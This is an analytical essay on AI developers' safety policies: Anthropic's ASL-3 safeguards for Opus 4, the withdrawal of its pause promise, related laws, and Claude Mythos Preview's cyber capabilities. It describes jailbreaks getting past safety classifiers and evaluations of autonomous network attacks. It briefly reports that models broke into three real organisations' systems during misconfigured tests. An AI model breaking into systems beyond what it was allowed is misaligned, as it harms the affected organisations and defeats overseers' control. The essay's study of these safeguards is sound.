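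The upper threshold was no help because no group could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also treated a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as a sign of significant risk. If that means the gap between the two groups' scores, it was unreachable too, because the gap could be at most 0.75.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 had improved too little to matter. Some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which the company published with the model.

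Several findings could have supported keeping the old safeguards. Every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes. Deloitte's staff thought the models' own errors would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

Some of the easier tests no longer distinguished between models. Even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average of 22.1% on a virology test. A graph in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that on most public multiple-choice tests in this field, models were mostly below the experts in early 2023 and have since clearly overtaken them.

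Anthropic at least had evidence from people using its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists an uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### What ASL-3 added and what it left out

Under its usual safeguards, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get past this training with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its limits. Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers also scan users' questions and Opus 4's answers, and block a narrow range of harmful information during the conversation. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower and more accurate systems check for jailbreaks afterwards, and Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting one that works across many dangerous questions.

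The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

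Anthropic deliberately limited what ASL-3 covers. The standard is not meant to stop people from getting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, or to address misuse unrelated to these weapons. Its security controls are not designed to keep out states that specifically target the company. Anthropic also assumed that a novice would need weeks or months of help from the model, and accepted weaker protection against anyone who needed only a little help.

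In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic concluded that its policy did not require safeguards to be "100% effective", because the drawbacks of such restrictive measures could far outweigh their benefits. It decided instead to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. Most people offered probabilistic insurance, by contrast, valued protection much less when it had a small chance of failing.

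Anthropic also forecast how often its safeguards would fail. It expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast doesn't translate directly into how effective the safeguards are, partly because an attacker who needs months of help gains less from occasional days when a jailbreak is available.

### What the safeguards cost

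Biologists were the most likely to notice the classifiers. Anthropic tested a way of retraining its classifiers to resist newly discovered jailbreaks. The retrained classifiers let through far fewer attacks, but they wrongly blocked 21.5% of harmless questions on a graduate-level biology test, up from 17.9%. Ordinary users seldom ask such questions, and Anthropic expected wrongful blocking to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but a virologist using Opus 4 all day could have found it a regular nuisance.

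Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. Anthropic checked that they were genuine, had basic security and had followed its rules. It offered exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with, which probably suited a large drug company better than a new laboratory or an independent researcher.

Anthropic's own costs were moderate. The classifiers needed some extra computing power, and 5.2% of employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range the company had anticipated in its policy. Anthropic later described the overall cost as reasonable.

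### Why Anthropic could afford to act early

Anthropic had done most of the work on the safeguards before it needed them. When it released Sonnet 3.7, it judged that model far enough below the threshold but expected later models to come close. It then decided to apply stricter safeguards to its next, most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. Before Opus 4 came out, it paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. By the time the ambiguous results for Opus 4 arrived, switching on the safeguards was relatively easy. A company that started building them only then would have had to delay its release or go ahead without them.

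Anthropic also wanted practice with the ASL-3 safeguards. It expected its first version to have faults and preferred to find them while the safeguards might still be unnecessary.

The remedy was also narrow, so most customers could use Opus 4 much as they would have without it. The cost-loss rule can justify such a remedy even when the probability of danger is small. Anthropic did not apply the rule, and argued that nobody could yet ground estimates of the risk in solid statistics. But a rough estimate is enough to apply the rule when the remedy's burden is this small relative to the possible loss.

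Finally, Anthropic could undo its decision by changing its own systems. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By contrast, the US government could not undo its vaccination of 40 million people in 1976.

In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (TIME), Perrigo called the release the policy's first real test. The test was easier than it might have been because Anthropic had largely made its decision before the results came in. It never had to choose between releasing a finished model and waiting for safeguards that did not yet exist.

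Perrigo's article also shows how differently people can describe the same verdict. It opens with a warning from Anthropic's chief scientist that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic. The company's announcement described a precaution that might prove unnecessary. In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described the danger as unlikely but very large in impact. These statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only one could easily have misjudged the danger.

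### Had Anthropic broken its promises?

Critics of the release mostly objected to how Anthropic had handled its own rules. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Critics said it had released an ASL-3 model without doing so.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was out of date, since a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the next level. The critics answered that the original promise had also covered the tests that would warn of the next level's approach. Anthropic also defended its process for changing the rules, which requires its board to approve any change after consulting a trust that the company set up to hold it to account. It had published the change, though readers had to open a marked-up copy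 of the policy to find it.

Critics also complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, about a week before the release. It does not require ASL-3 to protect the weights from "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process them or can request temporary access. Anthropic applied some controls to employees, such as requiring a second person's approval, and said it would keep improving its defences against insiders.

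Neither complaint shows that Opus 4 was more dangerous than Anthropic claimed. The company had tested for ASL-4 capabilities and found the model well short of them. But a promise made in advance is valuable because it still binds a company when keeping it becomes inconvenient. If a company changes its security standard a week before the first model that has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it met the standard by improving its security or by weakening the standard. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce either version of the standard.

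### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology under its framework and switched on the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

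Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so that the company gets a warning before a model is likely to reach one. In August 2025, the company's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of this kind. Like Japan's earthquake advisory, an alert lets the company respond to a weaker signal without treating it as a full emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had to decide whether an uncertain result should count as reaching a threshold.

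Anthropic's own safeguards became more valuable as other developers added similar ones, because attackers had fewer unprotected models to turn to.

### Testing the danger in a laboratory

The planning trial measured what people could write, which Anthropic acknowledged was a weak guide to what they could do in a laboratory. Anthropic had run a laboratory study with eight participants in 2024 and had seen no sign that Claude helped. But all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The tasks were fairly basic, so the study mainly suggested that a lack of hands-on skill might stop fewer novices than experts had assumed.

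Anthropic then helped pay for a much larger trial, which began about a month after the release of Opus 4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff grading the samples did not know which group each came from.

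The main result was how many people completed the core sequence, which consisted of three of the five tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

The results showed some signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

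Hong and his co-authors then combined the results in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. It estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The model gave an 85.5% chance that AI helped.

The trial gives little sign that small gains on single tasks compound over a long process. If AI made each of three tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and success on each was independent of the others, a person would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The same model's estimate for the whole core sequence was a factor of only 1.32, perhaps because the people who succeeded at one task were often those who would have succeeded at the others anyway.

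Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models often gave wrong answers on one task that required analysing genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

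Scale AI, a data company, reported very different results from a study done entirely on computers. Novices with AI did better than a group with only internet access on nearly all tasks, and beat experts on several benchmarks. The contrast again suggests that AI helped people more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work.

### What the trial says about the 2025 decision

The trial's completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are weaker evidence of safety than they might seem. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Tripled odds would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

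Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to triple a novice's odds or to make no difference. A trial like this one would miss a real tripling 27% of the time, and would correctly detect no effect about 95% of the time if there was none. After the result, their estimate of the chance of a tripling should fall to about 22% (0.27 ÷ 1.22). If the two possibilities were instead a doubling and no effect, the chance of a doubling would fall only from 50% to about 40%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

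The trial bears directly on the doubt that led to ASL-3. Opus 4 was among the models, and the participants resembled the people Anthropic was worried about, since 82% came from scientific or technical fields. The top of the 95% interval, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable. But the two figures measure different things, because Anthropic compared the quality of written plans, while the trial compared success at single laboratory tasks. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

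On balance, the trial makes it more likely that Opus 4 was below the threshold and that the alarm was false. Even so, Anthropic made a good decision given what it knew in May 2025. The results came out nine months after the release. If Anthropic had waited for them, it would have had to either withhold a valuable model from its customers until then or release it with weaker safeguards before anyone knew whether it was below the threshold. The ASL-3 safeguards cost much less than withholding the model and carried less risk than releasing it with weaker ones.

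### Why nobody stood down

Anthropic had said in 2025 that the trial would be important to its assessment of the risk. It called the results ambiguous six days after they came out, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post announcing its rewritten policy. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and said it had been working to improve them since their introduction. No other developer appears to have relaxed its safeguards because of the trial.

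Anthropic's reason was that the trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. This will be true of most trials of this kind. A good result for Opus 4 could have justified removing its safeguards, but by February 2026 the company had newer models to protect, which the trial had not tested.

Removing safeguards also requires stronger evidence than activating them. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 because it was unable to rule out the danger. To remove the ASL-3 safeguards, it would have to show that a model was clearly below the threshold, but its models were now capable enough to pass most of the quick tests it could have used to show this. Anthropic conceded that it could no longer make a strong case that a given model's risk was low, and that the same tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high. It was still free to remove the safeguards, but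 it was unlikely to get evidence that would justify doing so.

That may be acceptable while the safeguards impose little burden. But part of the burden falls on biologists whose questions the classifiers wrongly block, and a company that removed a precaution shortly before an attack would face far more blame than one that kept an unnecessary precaution for years. Anthropic had promised to review at least once a year whether its safeguards were sufficient, which is a different question from whether it still needed them.

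A developer could deal with this by deciding, when it adopts a precaution, what result would lead it to remove the precaution and when it will check. For Opus 4, Anthropic might have said it would remove the classifiers if the uplift in the laboratory trial was below a certain level. It would then have needed a trial large enough to detect that level, and this one was too small. A developer can also relax part of a precaution without settling whether the model is dangerous, for instance by exempting more laboratories or retraining the classifiers to let harmless biology questions through.

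## The promise to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026

Anthropic could activate ASL-3 on weak evidence because the safeguards were nearly ready and imposed little burden. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had also made a far more demanding promise, to stop if it became able to build more powerful models before it could build the safeguards for them. It made that promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, when keeping it looked likely to become much harder.

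### How an if-then commitment works

The promise was an if-then commitment. A developer says in advance that if a model reaches a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and work on the model will stop until they are. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests in such a scheme as tripwires rather than forecasts. The developer decides beforehand who will act and how, and doesn't have to predict when the capability will arrive.

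Deciding early matters because a company loses nothing by agreeing to a pause that is still hypothetical. Once a model is nearly finished, pausing means accepting a certain loss to avoid an uncertain danger, and people facing that kind of choice tend to risk the danger. A company that committed itself years earlier will be embarrassed if it backs out. Its staff also know which safeguards they have to finish before the next model can go ahead.

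The scheme depends on a clear test result. If the result is ambiguous, people who would have argued about whether to pause can instead argue about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disagreements can block action, and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a clear condition. In February 2026, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the company had revised this twice. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its models cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In the July revision, Anthropic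 also decided not to count cases where AI tools speed up research but other sources of progress slow down by as much, so the overall pace stays the same. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, with either more computing power or better methods.

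The company planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute below the level it was worried about. If a model narrowly avoided triggering one round of tests, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next round and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

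If a test triggered and the next set of security measures was ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would stop training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. What happened next depended on the answer:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay stopped until the security measures were in place.
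- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep offering customers its older models during one.

A footnote in the policy stated that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

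In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision tightened the policy by treating doubt about a model's capabilities as a reason for stronger safeguards, a rule that later triggered ASL-3 for Opus 4. But the company also added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

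By then other developers had made similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood that December. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Meta, for example, said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

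### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely, as they do at the threshold for models that could significantly help a team of experts make biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably misuse or steal them. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

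In some circumstances, Anthropic still promises to delay models that have crossed the threshold for automated research, but those circumstances now depend on its competitors. The table compares the two versions of the promise for a case in which Anthropic's safeguards are not good enough.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
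| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can contain the risk | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| One of them has such a model and weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No commitment to delay |
| Too little to say | Pause | Best judgement |

The last row shows a reversal in how Anthropic treats doubt. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 when it couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous, but under version 3.0 it has no firm duty to stop if it can't tell how careful its rivals are.

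In exchange, Anthropic promised to reveal more. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must admit when those risks are significant, even if rivals' models add as much. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain the comparison and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover, but because this wording states only an attitude, nobody could show that the company had broken it.

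### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gave in the new policy for withdrawing the promise was a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society comes from all AI developers together. If a careful developer paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

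Anthropic also doubted that it could build the safeguards for more dangerous models by itself. Its post announcing the change cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by setting itself an easier standard, but it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

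The company had hoped that governments would step in by this point. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would show everyone that the danger was real, and that other companies and governments would then require the same safeguards. Instead, the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for action, and governments put more weight on competitiveness and economic growth.

Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once that happened. Karnofsky saw no plausible way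 to provide this protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

He did not think such a pause would persuade anyone else. He expected that Anthropic would be unable for a long time to show either that the risk was low or that it was high. A company that paused during that time would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

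Karnofsky also thinks the promise distorted the company's work. Preparing for the next level felt like choosing between long shots and gradual improvements, while hoping the requirements would not apply soon. The promise also put pressure on Anthropic's assessment of the risk. This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment, because the people responsible for a finding have a strong reason not to make it if it would force their company to stop for years.

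Even the ASL-3 effort, which he considers a partial success, may have drawn attention toward protecting the weights and away from dull, general security improvements that would have guarded against more kinds of attack. He argues that rigid promises help only when a company has predicted the future well enough to make the right ones.

### The critics' case

Many of the critics commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. On this view, an if-then commitment is valuable because it holds even when the company would rather be free of it. The critic argued that the policy was never a commitment if Anthropic could change it whenever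 it liked.

Another commenter said the change broke a "meaningful promise" that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably partly true, but he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also said a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. METR's original 2023 proposal had included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead.

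The texts support the critics more than they support Karnofsky on what Anthropic promised. METR's clause was only a suggestion, and Anthropic's first policy contained a much narrower exception and a footnote that rejected other companies' models as an excuse. The October 2024 note came closer to METR's idea, but someone who read the policy in 2023 had good reason to think the promise did not depend on competitors. A company that used METR's clause would also have had to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 keeps part of this requirement in its reporting rules.

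The timing is the most damaging part of the case. A promise to pause is easy to make while the company is far from the threshold, and Anthropic benefited from it for more than two years. It gave the promise up when its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it. Anthropic does not deny this, since it says it wanted to restructure the policy before models reached the higher levels. One commenter complained that few people had mentioned how much money its leaders stood to make from a stock market listing. That gives outsiders a reason to want better evidence than the company's word, though it doesn't show that the leaders' reasons are wrong.

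Some critics objected less to the change than to how Anthropic handled the politics. One argued that if competition was forcing the company to abandon something good for human survival, its leaders should be telling the public as loudly as possible and asking for a general pause. Karnofsky replied in the thread that publishing the risks, setting out what the industry should do and inviting outside reviewers were all ways to promote regulation.

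In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but he appreciated its honesty. He argued that breaking a promise openly is better than breaking it silently later, and especially better than changing the rules just before a release. Anthropic had changed its security standard about a week before releasing Opus 4, so the open reversal was an improvement.

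### Is the dispute about evidence or competition?

Anthropic gives both ambiguous tests and competition as reasons for the change. Even if the tests showed beyond doubt that a new model had crossed the threshold for automated research, version 3.0 would not commit Anthropic to delay if a rival with weak safeguards had an equally capable model. But if Anthropic were far ahead of everyone else, it would have to delay once it judged that its model had crossed the threshold, even if the tests were still ambiguous. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that the risk was contained.

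Competition explains the withdrawal of the promise better than weak evidence does. Under the old policy, ambiguous results had triggered ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic could adopt alone and with little burden. Ambiguity became a reason not to act only when the required action was a long pause.

Evidence still matters because it affects what competitors do. Clear proof of danger might lead governments to restrict every developer, and Anthropic would then lose little by stopping. Better tests would make a general agreement easier to reach, but would not make it safe for one company to stop alone.

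In its competition argument, Anthropic claims that a pause could do harm. This goes further than the usual point that a pause is less effective because attackers can switch to a rival's model. The claim is true only if Anthropic's presence among the leading developers reduces the danger from other companies' models by more than its own work adds. It might, for example through research that rivals copy or through influence on new laws. But Anthropic gives no estimate of either effect, and almost any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could make the same argument.

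The claim also depends on how long the pause is. A developer that stops for three weeks to finish a safeguard probably loses little influence, but one that stops for three years may have almost none left. Karnofsky's argument is strongest against promising the long pause he expected, and it gives Anthropic much less reason to avoid promising short ones.

### OpenAI's clause for rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

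This clause is narrower than Anthropic's new rules because it applies only after a competitor has released something. Anthropic's commitment to delay can lapse earlier, once a competitor may soon develop a similar model and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that the competitor can contain the risk. A company that looks at what rivals may do soon can almost always find a reason to continue. If several companies reason this way, each can justify continuing by the recklessness it expects from the others, as Koessler and her colleagues feared.

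OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken safeguards in any area its framework covers, including biology, whereas Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's policy is therefore firmer than OpenAI's on the safeguards it already has, although it is looser on those it may need later.

Both companies make the decision themselves. OpenAI judges whether the risk has changed, and Anthropic judges whether it has a lead. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that without outside verification and enforcement, commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint.

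### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the text that METR reproduces. A company that ignores its own framework can therefore break the law and face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

But the law lets each company decide most of what its framework says. A company can drop a promise by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to stop companies from quietly ignoring their promises than from withdrawing them. It may also discourage strong promises, since a company can be fined for breaking a strict rule that it never had to adopt.

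Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to an if-then commitment. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it. They decide what counts as acceptable, subject to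 review by the EU's AI Office.

None of these rules would have clearly prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the new policy, notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for all three. Lawmakers adopted the practice of publishing a framework, but they did not require every company to pause at the same point, a requirement that would have dealt with the competition problem directly.

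### From stopping alone to slowing together

If the problem with a pause is that rivals continue, companies could agree to slow down together. Anthropic moved towards this idea within months of dropping its own promise. In June 2026 it published a post about models that can improve themselves, in which, Mint reports, it warned about them and called for an industry-wide pause. In July, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also discussed a coordinated slowdown.

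In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It set out three steps, as summarised by the news agency ANI: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

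The first step could make the others easier. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay a powerful model until it matches its competitors' safeguards, but only if it has strong evidence that those safeguards are good. Anthropic will often lack that evidence, because companies reveal little about their internal work. Evaluators inside several companies could supply some of it if they were allowed to report what they found.

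Companies that coordinated would still have to agree on which results should make them slow down, and the tests would be as ambiguous as before. A company that was behind would have reason to argue for a threshold that stopped only the leader. But each company would lose less ground to its competitors in a shared pause, so the companies could accept weaker evidence for it.

Anthropic did pause some of its training that summer, in response to incidents that had already happened rather than a danger forecast by an evaluation. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In a post on 31 August about its alignment and security work, it said it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It had also halted cyber evaluations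 run by outside testers. OpenAI also interrupted some of its training that summer.

Anthropic's new policy did not require it to pause, so a company can evidently do so without having promised to. But the pause was partial and short, and the evidence for it was unusually clear. The models had entered real companies' systems, so nobody had to decide whether a test score amounted to a dangerous capability. The 2023 policy was meant to make Anthropic pause earlier, in response to a warning alone. Waiting for an incident is tolerable when the first one is likely to be small, as these break-ins apparently were, but the first successful attack with a biological weapon might kill thousands of people.

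## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, released to defenders first

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave access to companies and non-profits that maintain widely used software, so they could find and fix security flaws in it before attackers had a similar tool.

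### What the model could do

According to the launch post, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's developers) within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

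This was much stronger evidence than Anthropic had for Opus 4 and biological weapons. The model had already found real flaws, so Anthropic didn't have to rely on a "cannot rule out" judgment. The harm that would follow was uncertain. Nobody knew how well the model would perform against a network that people were defending, how many attackers would use it, or how soon another developer would release something similar.

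The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In some, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to carry it out. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

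### What 3 in 10 does not mean

The result does not mean that Mythos Preview has a 30% chance of taking over a real company's network, because the simulation had no staff trying to stop the attack, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to get first. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

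Alarms matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. An attacker who fails on an unguarded network loses only some computing time, but a failed attempt on a guarded network may alert the staff, who can then shut the attacker out.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate on this network of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

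In other ways the result may understate the danger. AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and expected it to do better with a higher limit. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version in May, and it finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished a second simulation, of an industrial control network, that the April version had never finished.

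### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. It started with eleven partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which they would pay for it. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

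The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since it presumably runs the model for less than it charges. The restricted release also kept Mythos Preview from other customers who wanted it for ordinary work. It is a general-purpose model and had the highest scores of any model on several programming tests.

Anthropic planned to release models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses, and to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. It had built its biology classifiers before it needed them, but it finished this model before it had adequate safeguards for cybersecurity. Restricting access was therefore the main way to release the model without exposing the public to its dangerous uses.

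### What the delay has to achieve

Restricting access prevents some harm because attackers can't use the model. But that benefit ends when they get a similar model from somebody else. The restriction will mostly have postponed attacks unless defenders have used the time to fix flaws that attackers would have exploited.

How well a delay works therefore depends mainly on what other people do during it. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real and report it to the maintainers, who have to write a fix. Users then have to install the fix. Until all of these steps are finished, attackers can still exploit the flaw.

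Finding flaws faster than people can fix them can even make things worse. Anthropic follows researchers' convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. The deadline pressures maintainers to act, but if they are overwhelmed, attackers can learn about a flaw before it is fixed.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

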